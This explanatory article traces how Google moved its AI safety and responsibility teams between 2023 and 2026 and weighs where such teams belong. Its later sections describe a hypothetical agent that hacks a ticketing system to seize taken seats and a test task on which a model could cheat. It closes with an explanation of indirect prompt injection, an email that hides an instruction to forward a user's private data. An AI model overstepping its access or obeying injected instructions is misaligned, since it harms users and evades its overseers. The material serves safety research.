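# Google's consolidation of AI safety and responsibility teams into Google DeepMind

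## Google's AI safety and responsibility teams before 2023

Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models, Google's main AI systems. Google formed the unit in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, with the Brain team, a research group inside Google. Since then, Google has also repeatedly moved the staff who work to prevent its AI from doing harm. In 2024 it moved some of them to Google DeepMind and others to Trust and Safety, a company-wide team. In August 2026 Google announced that a responsibility team of about 90 people would move from Google DeepMind to Global Affairs, the division that handles legal, compliance, public policy and lobbying work.

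Before 2023, several Google divisions shared AI safety and responsibility work, and one of the teams lost both its leaders within three months. People have disagreed since before the merger about where such teams belong. Some want them beside the engineers who build the models, some want one responsibility office for the whole company, and others want reviewers independent of both the laboratory and the policy division.

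### What the teams do

Frontier safety research covers severe risks from the most capable AI models, such as a model helping someone make a weapon or acting against its developers' intentions. A typical task is to train a model toward one goal, then test whether it competently pursues a different, unintended goal in a new situation.

Product responsibility is work to keep AI features that people use now from causing harm, for example by showing bias, giving bad medical advice or endangering children. In a small example from Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), a product fairness team held local focus groups before Google Shopping launched its Style AI feature in countries such as India and Brazil. The focus groups helped the developers find images and clothing that suited shoppers there.

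Google's company-wide Trust and Safety team fights abuse of the company's services and also tests AI products. Catching phishing sites is a standard task in trust and safety work. In March 2022, Google's Chrome browser began using a machine-learning model that identified 2.5 times as many potentially malicious sites and phishing attacks as the previous model, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022).

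In spring 2020 Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, helped the researcher Timnit Gebru get a promotion. He suggested that she help colleagues who were developing large language models (AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text) do so in line with the company's AI principles. According to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, Gebru took the advice, and her next paper on language models led to her departure. The managers in her reporting line, who set her team's budget, priorities and promotions, also had power over her research subject and her right to publish.

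### DeepMind's safety and ethics researchers

DeepMind, led by chief executive Demis Hassabis, did most of the frontier safety research. It belonged to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and was separate from Google's own research division, though its leaders had sought more autonomy.

Two teams at DeepMind worked on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its designers want. The Alignment team, under Rohin Shah, ran many small projects to generate new approaches. The Scalable Alignment team, under Geoffrey Irving, tried the most promising approaches on the largest language models. One of its ideas was debate, in which researchers train two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. Allan Dafoe led a third team, Strategy and Governance.

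Shah's team told applicants in 2022 that they would have a lot of freedom. To start a project, a researcher had to convince a manager that it would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe about as well as the alternatives, and then find enough collaborators. This account was written for recruiting and is probably flattering, but it describes managers who wanted the team to study what could go wrong.

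DeepMind also had a research unit working on the social effects of AI, which Legassick and Harding (2017) announced in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*. The unit aimed to help technologists put ethics into practice and to help society anticipate and direct the effects of AI. Outside fellows advised it.

DeepMind had its own Institutional Review Committee for decisions about particular projects. The committee met every two weeks to examine projects, papers and collaborations, and its changing membership included machine learning researchers, ethicists, safety and security experts, engineers and policy staff. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) describes how the committee handled AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. DeepMind first asked more than 30 outside specialists, in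 fields from biosecurity to human rights, what could go wrong. It had considered leaving out low-confidence predictions, but the specialists persuaded it to keep them and label them clearly. The committee then endorsed a broad release, with open code and a free public database.

So DeepMind could review its own work without going through Google's reviewers, and it did listen to outsiders. But AlphaFold was an easy case, because the specialists thought it would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins, and many of them argued for free access. The episode is little evidence of what the committee would have done if its members had wanted to hold back something that the laboratory badly wanted to release.

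### The Brain team and the Ethical AI group

The Brain team was part of Google Research, Google's general computer science research division (Alba and Love, 2023). Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president and Cambridge professor, led the team. Brain worked chiefly on advancing machine learning. Other groups in Google Research studied AI's social effects, and the best known of these was Ethical AI.

Ethical AI began in 2017, when two colleagues asked Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who had come from Microsoft the year before, to manage them. Gebru joined as co-lead in September 2018. She had become known outside the field for showing that some facial recognition products worked badly on people with darker skin. Samy Bengio, a research manager, and Megan Kacholia, a vice president, oversaw the group under Dean.

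The group did its own research and advised other parts of the company, which took some of its advice and resisted the rest. In spring 2020 Gebru wanted to study whether self-driving cars from Waymo, another Alphabet company, detected pedestrians of all skin tones equally well. Google's lawyers asked the researchers to speak to Waymo first, and the meetings went on for months before the study could start. Waymo told Bloomberg that it wanted any conclusions to be reliable. Gebru and Mitchell had already complained to Dean in late 2018 about sexism and harassment in the research division. Dean doubted parts of what they told him and promised to look into the rest.

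The open break came in November 2020 over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by Gebru, Mitchell and others. The paper surveyed the risks of large language models, including the risk that a model trained on prejudiced text from the internet will repeat the prejudice, and referred throughout to BERT, a Google model used in the company's search engine. Kacholia told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru refused by email and set out conditions, adding that if Google could not meet them she would settle on a last day. On 2 December Kacholia replied that Google could not meet the conditions and accepted her resignation, effective immediately.

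Google maintains that Gebru resigned. In a message quoted by VentureBeat, Dean wrote that Google accepted and respected "her decision to resign". MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that Dean told staff the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". In his view, it ignored too much relevant research, including work on reducing bias in language models, and its authors had not allowed the usual time for internal review.

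Gebru says that Google fired her and that she had only asked to discuss a leaving date after her holiday. She told Fortune (2020) that her managers had dismissed her over a different email, sent to an internal list for women and their allies, in which she accused the company of paying lip service to diversity. According to her, they found the message "inconsistent with the duties of a manager". Her co-authors said that they had shown the paper to others at Google, and several researchers told Bloomberg that the company did not enforce its review deadline evenly.

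Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google ended her employment immediately when it could have negotiated a date, so "resigned" is at best a generous description. Google's motives are less clear than the order of events. Dean's criticisms of the paper may have been sincere, but uneven enforcement weakens the complaint about the deadline, and Dean oversaw both language model research and the researchers criticising the models.

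Google then cut off Mitchell's access to its network in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. The company told Axios that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by taking out confidential business documents and other employees' private data (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). Mitchell wrote that Gebru's firing had set off "a domino effect of trauma" for the team and that Google was now punishing them for it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Mitchell had been sending herself old emails in which she and Gebru discussed their experiences of discrimination. Both accounts could be true, since such emails could well contain colleagues' private data. Bengio, whom the team regarded as an ally, resigned that April.

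### Marian Croak's responsible AI centre

The day before it fired Mitchell, Google put most of its research on responsible AI under one executive, Marian Croak, an engineer with more than 200 patents who had until then overseen the reliability of Google's systems. The announcement, *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google* (Hejazi Moghadam, 2021), introduced her as the founder of a new centre of expertise within Google Research. In it, Croak said that the field had yet to agree on whose definition of fairness or safety to use, and that she wanted a more diplomatic conversation about it.

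Croak took over the Ethical AI group, other fairness researchers, and the engineers who built fairness tools for products, according to Grant and Bass's *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (2021). Telecompaper's *Google appoints head of new centre on responsible AI* (2021) put the total at ten teams, including some that worked on accessibility and on health algorithms. Kacholia lost her authority over these researchers, but they still worked under Dean, Croak's manager, who had publicly defended Gebru's removal.

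Google also revised its review of research papers to make it more consistent, and it appointed human resources specialists to look at sensitive departures. In a memo, Dean gave the legal department a permanent role in reviewing sensitive research, which some researchers thought unhealthy. He also told the ethics researchers to discuss possible remedies whenever they raised a problem. Others working on responsible AI were more hopeful about their prospects at Google but did not want Bloomberg to quote them.

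The centre later became Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology, and Google planned to expand it to 200 people. Its groups were the Responsible AI teams that moved to Google DeepMind in 2024. They published research and built software for checking data and models for bias. In June 2022 they introduced a long questionnaire that let product teams grade their own use of machine learning and get a list of things to improve.

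### RESIN and Trust and Safety

The Responsible Innovation team, or RESIN, which Jen Gennai founded in 2018, advised on whether products could launch. Croak's researchers did not make that decision. In June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google published its AI Principles. They listed seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of application that Google promised not to pursue, including weapons. Gennai helped write the principles, and RESIN's job was to apply them. The team started with half a dozen full-time staff.

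Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* sets out the steps of a review. A review began when a team asked for advice or when reviewers picked a case from a running list of new papers and product ideas. The reviewers worked out which principles applied, then weighed the likely benefits and harms, consulted specialists in fields such as privacy and security, and looked at earlier decisions for precedent. They then decided whether the project should go ahead, and could recommend tests or changes.

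In 2022 RESIN adopted a more formal way to score risk. Reviewers multiplied the size of a possible harm by its likelihood and frequency. They first made this estimate as if no safeguards existed, called the result the inherent risk, and used it to decide which cases needed the most attention. They also counted the harm of not launching, such as the harm from delaying a tool for diagnosing disease. A review could end in approval, approval with recommendations, or a demand for more thorough rework.

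RESIN was the middle of three layers. Product teams below it had their own specialists in privacy, user research, and trust and safety. The hardest cases went up to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating group of senior product, research and business executives, for a decision. In December 2018 Google reported more than 100 reviews in the first six months and said it had held back a general-purpose facial recognition service. In 2021 the council ruled that research on large language models could continue with caution, but that no such model should launch without a full review.

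In 2022, Google reviewed Imagen, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Because the reviewers worried about fake images of real people, Google stopped the model from drawing people at all, even in internal tests. Employees complained that other companies' models had no such limit. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and found that existing software could reliably identify the photorealistic ones. Google relaxed the rule to allow people whose faces did not look like photographs. It still did not release Imagen to the public that year, partly because the model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when it drew people at work.

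Google chose which cases to publish, so they are weak evidence of how often reviewers stopped something. Most reviews ended in permission to launch if the team followed the reviewers' suggestions. Outside large language models, the process also relied a good deal on teams volunteering for review. RESIN was independent of the researchers whose work it examined but not of Google's business executives, who made the final decision on the most important cases.

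In 2022, Google moved RESIN into the Office of Compliance and Integrity, which was part of Global Affairs, according to OODA Loop. (Google split the team up in January 2024.) RESIN and Croak's researchers still passed work back and forth. *Lift as you lead* (Jana, 2022) describes a dataset that the Google Translate team had made to study gender bias. Gennai's staff at RESIN checked it against the AI Principles and recommended that the team publish a data card, a short document on how the dataset was made and tested. A designer from Croak's team helped produce the card. The two groups were in different divisions, one in research and the other alongside the lawyers, but at least in a case like this the separation did no visible harm.

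Gennai worked in Trust and Safety for years before she founded RESIN, and her work there included fairness in machine learning. Trust and Safety served the whole company, but product teams also had their own trust and safety experts, so some of this work happened alongside engineers long before Google moved a responsibility team into Google DeepMind.

In January 2023 Croak and Gennai (2023), in *Responsible AI*, presented Google's yearly review of this work together, both still in their posts. On the eve of the merger, three months later, the teams and their managers were:

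- **DeepMind:** Demis Hassabis, with Rohin Shah (Alignment), Geoffrey Irving (Scalable Alignment) and Allan Dafoe (Strategy and Governance) leading the safety and governance teams.
- **Brain team:** Zoubin Ghahramani, in Google Research under Jeff Dean.
- **Responsible AI teams:** Marian Croak, in Google Research; she reported to Dean from her appointment in 2021.
- **RESIN:** Jen Gennai, in the Office of Compliance and Integrity within Global Affairs.
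- **Trust and Safety:** a company-wide team, part of Global Affairs by 2024; its vice president in 2026 was Laurie Richardson.

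## Which teams moved and to whom they reported

Between April 2023 and August 2026, Google gave most of these teams new managers, some more than once, usually as part of a larger reorganisation to build and release models faster. Google had declared a "code red" in late 2022, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, because it feared for its search business (Nolan, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026). Within months, it merged Brain and DeepMind.

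### The merger of April 2023

On 20 April 2023 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, announced that the Brain team would leave Google Research and join DeepMind in a single unit under Demis Hassabis. Zoubin Ghahramani, who had led Brain under Jeff Dean, joined the unit's research leadership. According to *Announcing Google DeepMind* (Hassabis, 2023), he reported there to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had started DeepMind's deep learning team. Eli Collins became vice president of product. Hassabis also created a Scientific Board under Kavukcuoglu to oversee the direction of research. He planned to choose its members with Kavukcuoglu, Ghahramani, Dean and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. He told staff that the unit would build general AI "safely and responsibly", but did not mention any safety or ethics team.

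Dean became chief scientist of both Google DeepMind and Google Research, and reported to Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis called this an "elevated role" in *Google DeepMind*. Dean's first task was to lead work on the series of multimodal models that became Gemini, which handle images and sound as well as text. Two people familiar with the change told Alba and Love that Dean was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams. Both descriptions can be true, but the loss of management duties mattered more to the Responsible AI teams, because their head, Marian Croak, had reported to Dean.

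Croak's Responsible AI teams stayed in Google Research, which now reported to James Manyika. Manyika already ran a group of teams called Tech & Society. Pichai listed responsible AI among the division's fields, alongside algorithms, privacy, quantum computing, health and climate.

The fairness researchers' reporting line also moved further from that of the people who built Google's largest models. In 2022 Dean managed both Croak and Ghahramani, so he could settle a dispute between a fairness researcher and a Brain engineer. A year later the researcher worked under Manyika and the engineer under Hassabis. If the two executives could not agree, only Pichai had authority over both. But the fairness researchers now worked under a senior executive who, unlike Dean during the dispute with Gebru, was not also in charge of building the models.

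DeepMind's Alignment, Scalable Alignment, and Strategy and Governance teams remained under Hassabis. But DeepMind had been a laboratory with its own research agenda, and Google now expected it to supply the models for Google's products.

### The split of RESIN in January 2024

In January 2024, Google split up RESIN, by then a team of about 30, as Wired reported. Most of its members moved to Trust and Safety. Google's own public account came three months later, when Pichai told staff in *Building for our AI future* that the company had recently moved "other responsibility teams" into its central Trust and Safety team. He did not name RESIN, but the timing and destination are consistent with its move.

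RESIN and Trust and Safety were both in Global Affairs, so most of RESIN's staff changed teams but stayed in the division under the same president. Their new colleagues specialized in abuse and testing rather than compliance.

RESIN's reviewers had judged whether a project should go ahead. Pichai described the work of the enlarged Trust and Safety team as "AI testing and evals", meaning evaluations of how a model behaves. The two jobs overlap, but a tester can measure, for example, how often an image model draws a real person, while a reviewer has to decide whether Google should offer a model that can do so. Pichai did not explain who would make the reviewers' kind of decision after the split. He wrote that Google was standardising its launch requirements for AI features, so some form of launch review continued.

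### The AI Safety and Alignment organization

In February 2024 TechCrunch reported that Google DeepMind was setting up an AI Safety and Alignment organization under Anca Dragan, a computer scientist from the University of California, Berkeley. It joined work on the safety of current Gemini models with research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical future AI that could do most of what people can do. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, described its parts later that year:

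- **Gemini Safety** worked on safety training for the current Gemini models.
- **Voices of All in Alignment** looked for ways to align a model with people who hold different values and viewpoints.
- **AGI Safety & Alignment** studied severe risks from more capable models. It grew out of DeepMind's Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams.

The leadership team of AGI Safety & Alignment now consisted of Rohin Shah, who had led the Alignment team; Allan Dafoe, who had led Strategy and Governance; Dragan; and Dave Orr. Legg was the executive sponsor. A sponsor usually advocates for a team among senior executives but doesn't run it day to day, so Legg's title does not establish who Dragan's manager was, though Hassabis was at the top of the reporting line either way.

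The AGI team kept much of DeepMind's earlier research programme. It was still studying debate between AI systems, with disappointing results. In one set of experiments, the debaters had information that the judge, a weaker AI model, lacked. In theory, listening to a debate should help such a judge almost as much as seeing all the information, but the judges did significantly worse with a debate than with full access to the information. Weak judges that already had the same information as the debaters did no better with a debate than without one. Shah and his colleagues thought the models were simply poor at judging, and planned to train them for it. They published these results, which suggests that the team still had a fair amount of scientific freedom after the merger, although the findings did Google no commercial harm.

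The same team also had a Frontier Safety group, which tested Gemini models for dangerous abilities and led the work on the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's rules for such tests and for acting on the results. The framework had to cover many uses of language models across Google, whereas a smaller company might have only one chatbot and one service for outside developers. Shah and colleagues noted that this affected how Google consulted its divisions and put the framework into practice. Hassabis did not manage most of those divisions, so his staff could write a rule for Google's search engine, for instance, but needed another division to apply it.

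Some people at Google who worked on responsibility were outside Dragan's organization. Shah and colleagues mentioned "our Ethics and Responsibility teams" as collaborators, for example on *The Ethics of Advanced Assistants*, a study of AI assistants that covered manipulation and persuasion. Her organization handled technical safety research and trained Gemini to be safe, while other teams worked on social effects. Treating them all as one "safety team" would obscure what happened in 2026, when Google moved a responsibility team and left the AGI safety researchers where they were, as far as outsiders can tell.

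### The two homes created in April 2024

In April 2024 Pichai announced that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind, to be closer to where Google built its models. He also moved Google Research's remaining teams that built large models there. Divisions that wanted to use a model in a product would now go to one place for it. Google Research continued to work on computing systems, the foundations of machine learning, and applied science and society. Yossi Matias led Google Research and reported to Manyika.

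The Responsible AI teams had worked under Dean until April 2023 and under Manyika until April 2024. Hassabis was now their third senior executive in about a year. Pichai did not list the groups that moved, say who would manage them inside Google DeepMind, or mention Croak. Their reporting line is therefore unclear at the level of middle managers, who usually settle budgets and promotions.

Pichai wrote that the changes would bring "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level". This is plausible for a single team, since a researcher who studies bias in Gemini has an easier time if the engineers who train it work in the same unit. It is less convincing across the company, because Google had split responsibility work between two heads. The former Google Research teams were in Google DeepMind, under Hassabis, while the former RESIN staff were in Trust and Safety, under the head of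 Global Affairs.

Three Google divisions shared responsibility for the Gemini chatbot in the summer of 2024, and no executive below Pichai had authority over all three. If the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, researchers in Google DeepMind could study why the model produced the answer and how to train it differently. Trust and Safety could test the chatbot and look for similar answers. The team that ran the chatbot was in a third division, Knowledge & Information, which also ran Google's search engine.

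Before 2024, Google had responsibility and safety teams in DeepMind, Google Research and Global Affairs. Afterwards, it had them mainly in Google DeepMind and Global Affairs. The word "consolidation" is therefore only partly accurate for the responsibility teams, though it fits Google's model builders, nearly all of whom ended up in one unit.

### The Gemini app joins Google DeepMind

On 17 October 2024 Google moved the team behind the Gemini app, its consumer chatbot, from Knowledge & Information to Google DeepMind. The team was led by Sissie Hsiao. Pichai (2024), in *The AI opportunity*, expected the move to get new models into the app faster and to make post-training more efficient. Post-training is the later stage of training, when engineers turn a raw model into a helpful assistant and do much of the work on its safety.

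Prabhakar Raghavan, who had led Knowledge & Information, became Google's chief technologist, and Nick Fox took over the division. Google DeepMind got the Gemini app, the most important of Google's conversational products, but the teams that worked on the older Google Assistant for phones and home devices went to another division, Platforms & Devices.

No safety team changed its manager that day, but the move affected every safety team in Google DeepMind. Hassabis was now in charge of the people who built Gemini, the people who ran the mass-market app based on it, and many of the people responsible for finding problems with both. This shortened the path from a safety finding to a change in the app. It also made the executive above the safety researchers responsible for a large consumer product, which had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026.

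The AGI safety team was still in Google DeepMind in July 2026, when Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, described their team as the unit's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risks, such as human extinction. The team was also working more closely with the Gemini engineers. It had earlier tended to avoid Gemini's day-to-day priorities, because these took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks, but it now chose projects that it could put into Gemini itself. In an undated job posting, *Senior Technical Program Manager, AI Safety*, Google DeepMind advertised for one programme manager to coordinate both kinds of work. The manager would join a group called Post-Training & Alignment, with work ranging from evaluation infrastructure for Gemini to a portfolio of AGI safety research.

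Frontier safety work had spread well beyond Dragan's organization. Shah's team did much of the work behind the first Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar wrote, frontier safety work involved "a huge number of teams across Google". They mentioned partner teams that had developed tests for harmful manipulation and for cyberattacks, and security staff who helped them monitor AI agents inside the company. So even before Google moved another team, its organization chart did not reliably show who did the work.

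### New leadership in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became chair of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president and reported to Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he would be responsible for Gemini, frontier AI research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve developers. They did not mention the safety or responsibility teams.

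Dean left Google at the same time to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le went with him, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role amid a major*. Dean's departure probably didn't change any safety team's reporting line, because he had stopped managing large teams in 2023. But staff still thought his support was worth seeking. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had tried to enlist him against a deal that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. The effort failed, and Turner resigned in June.

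Google DeepMind's safety teams now ultimately reported to Kavukcuoglu, who had worked at DeepMind for 13 years. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* quotes a memo in which he told staff that the unit's mission to build AI responsibly had not changed. He also wrote that his "primary focus" was a clear path to delivering the Gemini roadmap. A new head would naturally write this when the unit's flagship model was months late, so the memo is weak evidence of how he would treat safety researchers.

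Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the change meant power was moving from London, where Hassabis worked, to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu worked. They also thought the laboratory would lose some of its independence without its own chief executive. One said Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting to Mountain View and said Google DeepMind would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy.

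The engineer did not specify which reporting lines had moved, so the claim is hard to check. Some evidence suggests that Hassabis had already withdrawn from daily management. He wrote in his farewell note that Gemini had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders "for a while". Another engineer told Nolan that he had never seen Hassabis walk around the part of the office where people worked on Gemini, although Google said Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View. If Kavukcuoglu was already making most of the decisions about Gemini, the August announcement changed the safety teams' daily work less than it changed the titles of the executives above them.

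### The transfer to Global Affairs

Three weeks later, Google told its AI Responsibility team, about 90 people under Helen King, that they would move from Google DeepMind to Global Affairs. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal first reported the move after reviewing the internal email announcing it. Other outlets relied on her report, including the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks in *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026). Details that recur in several articles therefore often come from one source, so the repetition adds little to their reliability. The move itself is fairly certain, because Google gave the Journal a statement defending it.

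The team tested Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon. It also studied how chatbots affect users, including psychological effects. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays the Journal's reporting, some members feared for their independence and their access to the Gemini developers. Some asked to join research teams that would stay in Google DeepMind, and Google refused. Google's stated reason was to bring its responsibility teams "closer together".

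DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) put the transfer in early September, as part of a wider reorganisation. It is unclear whether Google completed the transfer on schedule or who manages the team now. King led the team in Google DeepMind, but she may not have moved with it or kept the job. The new reporting line leads to the president of Global Affairs. Kent Walker has that title in an undated interview with Duffy in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, and he already held it in June 2022, when he was also Google's general counsel.

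The AGI safety researchers appear to have stayed. In July, Shah and Farquhar described their team as part of Google DeepMind. On 14 August, less than two weeks before news of the transfer broke, Google was still recruiting for the team under the DeepMind name (*Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind*, 2026). The refused requests would also have made no sense unless some research teams were staying. Daily News' unsigned summary, *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, adds that groups covering model behaviour, privacy and security would stay and that the departing team would keep its access to Google DeepMind's computers. It lists no sources, so these details need confirmation.

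If the transfer went ahead as planned, it split frontier safety work between two divisions. People who test Gemini for weapons risks would report to Global Affairs, while people who develop the Frontier Safety Framework, which guides how Google acts on such tests, would report to Kavukcuoglu. The two groups could still work together, as many teams across Google already did on frontier safety. But if they disagreed about whether a result was serious, they would no longer share a superior inside the laboratory.

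### Whether the team that left was the team that arrived

The public record does not show that the responsibility researchers Google moved into Google DeepMind in 2024 were the same ones it moved out in 2026. Pichai never named the teams that moved in 2024, and accounts of the 2026 transfer do not include the AI Responsibility team's origins.

Public information about their work suggests that the groups were at least partly different. The Responsible AI teams from Google Research were known for their work on fairness and bias, while the team that left in 2026 tested for weapons risks and studied the psychology of chatbot users. This does not prove that the people were different, because a team can change its subject in two years, especially when the technology changes this fast.

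DeepMind also had its own ethics researchers, in the unit it announced in 2017, long before anyone arrived from Google Research. The AI Responsibility team may have come from those researchers, the 2024 arrivals, people who had worked on frontier safety, or some combination of them. A combination seems most likely, given how often Google merged and renamed these groups, but this is a guess. Settling the question would require staff lists or the career histories of many of the 90 people.

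RESIN's history is closer to a return to Global Affairs, though the people involved are different. Google's main reviewers of AI projects worked in that division until 2024, when Google split the team but kept most of them there. Google later decided to send the AI Responsibility team to Global Affairs as well. If Trust and Safety was still in Global Affairs in 2026, the transfer would put two large parts of Google's responsibility work under one president for the first time since the merger.

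### Reporting lines before and after each move

The table gives the most senior relevant manager where the immediate one is not public.

| Date | Team | Before | After | Announcement or report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Brain team | Jeff Dean, Google Research | Koray Kavukcuoglu, under Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Hassabis |
| April 2023 | Responsible AI teams | Jeff Dean, Google Research | James Manyika, Google Research | Pichai and Hassabis |
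| January 2024 | RESIN | Office of Compliance and Integrity, Global Affairs | Mostly Trust and Safety, Global Affairs | Wired |
| February 2024 | Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams, by then merging into one AGI safety team | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Anca Dragan, under Hassabis, Google DeepMind | TechCrunch |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams | James Manyika, Google Research | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Pichai |
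| October 2024 | Gemini app team | Prabhakar Raghavan, Knowledge & Information | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Pichai |
| August 2026 | Teams remaining in Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, chief executive | Koray Kavukcuoglu, senior vice president, under Sundar Pichai | Pichai and Hassabis |
| September 2026 (planned) | AI Responsibility team | Helen King, under Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind | Global Affairs; immediate manager unclear | Wall Street Journal, relayed by Shopifreaks; date from DIGITIMES |

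## The case for placing safety teams beside the model builders

In April 2024, Pichai wanted the Responsible AI teams in Google DeepMind so they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". He expected the move to change how they worked "at crucial points in the development cycle" and to strengthen the feedback loop between models, products and users. He gave these reasons only a few lines in a long memo that was mostly about speed. Safety researchers at Google DeepMind have since made a similar case in more detail.

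The argument is that engineers settle many of a model's safety properties while they train it, and people outside the laboratory usually see the model later, when it is hard to change. Researchers who share managers, code and computing power with the engineers can turn a finding into a fix sooner. On this view, a company that wants safer models should put its safety researchers beside the people who train them.

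### How much training settles

*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that are already taken. A filter that checks the system's answers for dangerous text could easily miss this, because the answer might be an ordinary booking confirmation. It would be better to train the system not to do it. In a July 2025 talk, *What to optimize for*, Dragan called the choice of what to optimize a deeper and harder question than how to optimize it. At Google, the people who train Gemini make that choice for it.

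The most direct evidence comes from Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, an experiment on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Google trains such models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers, and in reinforcement learning, it tries tasks and gets rewards for good results. The researchers took versions that had only been pretrained, fine-tuned them on Gemini's own mix of examples without reinforcement learning, and compared them with the versions Google had released.

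The tests covered ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that looked harmful, and a programming task on which a model could cheat. The researchers also ran both versions on 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users. The scores were very similar, so reinforcement learning seems to have added little to the safety of these models.

The experiment does not separate the effect of pretraining from that of fine-tuning, and the researchers warned that the result might not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini. One commenter suggested that Google might be bad at using reinforcement learning for safety. That could be true, but the argument for closeness depends only on Gemini's behaviour being largely in place well before release. The experiment also illustrates the value of closeness because it required half-trained versions of Gemini and Google's own training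 examples, which outsiders do not have.

### What can still change after training

In an interview recorded in December 2025, Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety team, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin why late changes are difficult. Google has to produce a single set of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Those weights must meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as following instructions, speaking many languages and running fast. A change that makes the model safer can unexpectedly interfere with several other requirements, so Google DeepMind can make only a few safety changes at a time. Shah advised outsiders to treat the company as if it were apathetic, although he thinks it does care, and to tell it exactly what to do and why that won't hurt anything else.

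Filters outside the model are easier to change, and Google can aim them at particular prompts. Google can also refuse to release a model. Shah said that Google DeepMind tests every model before launch for present-day harms, such as helping to write a suicide note or inciting violence, and that "if the numbers are sufficiently bad, we won't launch that model".

"Too late" is an exaggeration, because a reviewer in another division can still demand a filter or a delay. In 2022, concerns from RESIN's reviewers led Google to stop Imagen from generating images of people. But such a reviewer mostly can't get the model itself fixed without holding up the release. That is a real loss, though Shah's account also implies that requests from safety researchers inside the laboratory have to compete with a hundred other requirements for the same few changes.

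### The path from a finding to a fix

In an early 2025 recruiting post for Google DeepMind, Shah wrote that his team should concentrate on research that Google would eventually want to build into its own practice and research that needed a big laboratory's computing power, model weights or confidential knowledge. He had previously thought the team should study whatever seemed most important. He wrote that none of its projects lacked computing power and that the main shortage was people. Google also had engineers for every layer of its systems, down to the chips, so there was always a team that could help with a technical problem.

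He admitted that bureaucracy caused long delays and sometimes blocked things "for silly reasons". His team took important disputes to more senior managers. A shared reporting line should help most in these disputes, because a manager in charge of both sides can tell the engineers to make time.

Sharing code can matter as much as sharing managers. Google runs Gemini on highly optimized software, and researchers who wanted to use the model's internal activity to detect misuse had to solve several awkward engineering problems. Arthur Conmy, a safety researcher, solved them while working with the Gemini Safety team on fairly minor policy violations. According to another 2025 recruiting post from Google DeepMind, later projects could reuse his work with much less effort. Google DeepMind has also advertised for a senior scientist to design safety training for Gemini, work with the AGI safety team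 and be responsible for "the path from research to production".

Google could, however, give a safety team in another division access to the same code, models and computers. The argument for putting the teams together depends on the idea that such access tends to shrink when no common manager protects it, which is plausible in a company of Google's size but hard to prove from outside.

### Instructions hidden in outside text

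The best-documented example began with a security problem that researchers call indirect prompt injection. Suppose a user asks Gemini to summarize new emails, and one contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's private data to a stranger. Gemini may follow the instruction, because language models do not reliably distinguish the user's instructions from text they are only supposed to read.

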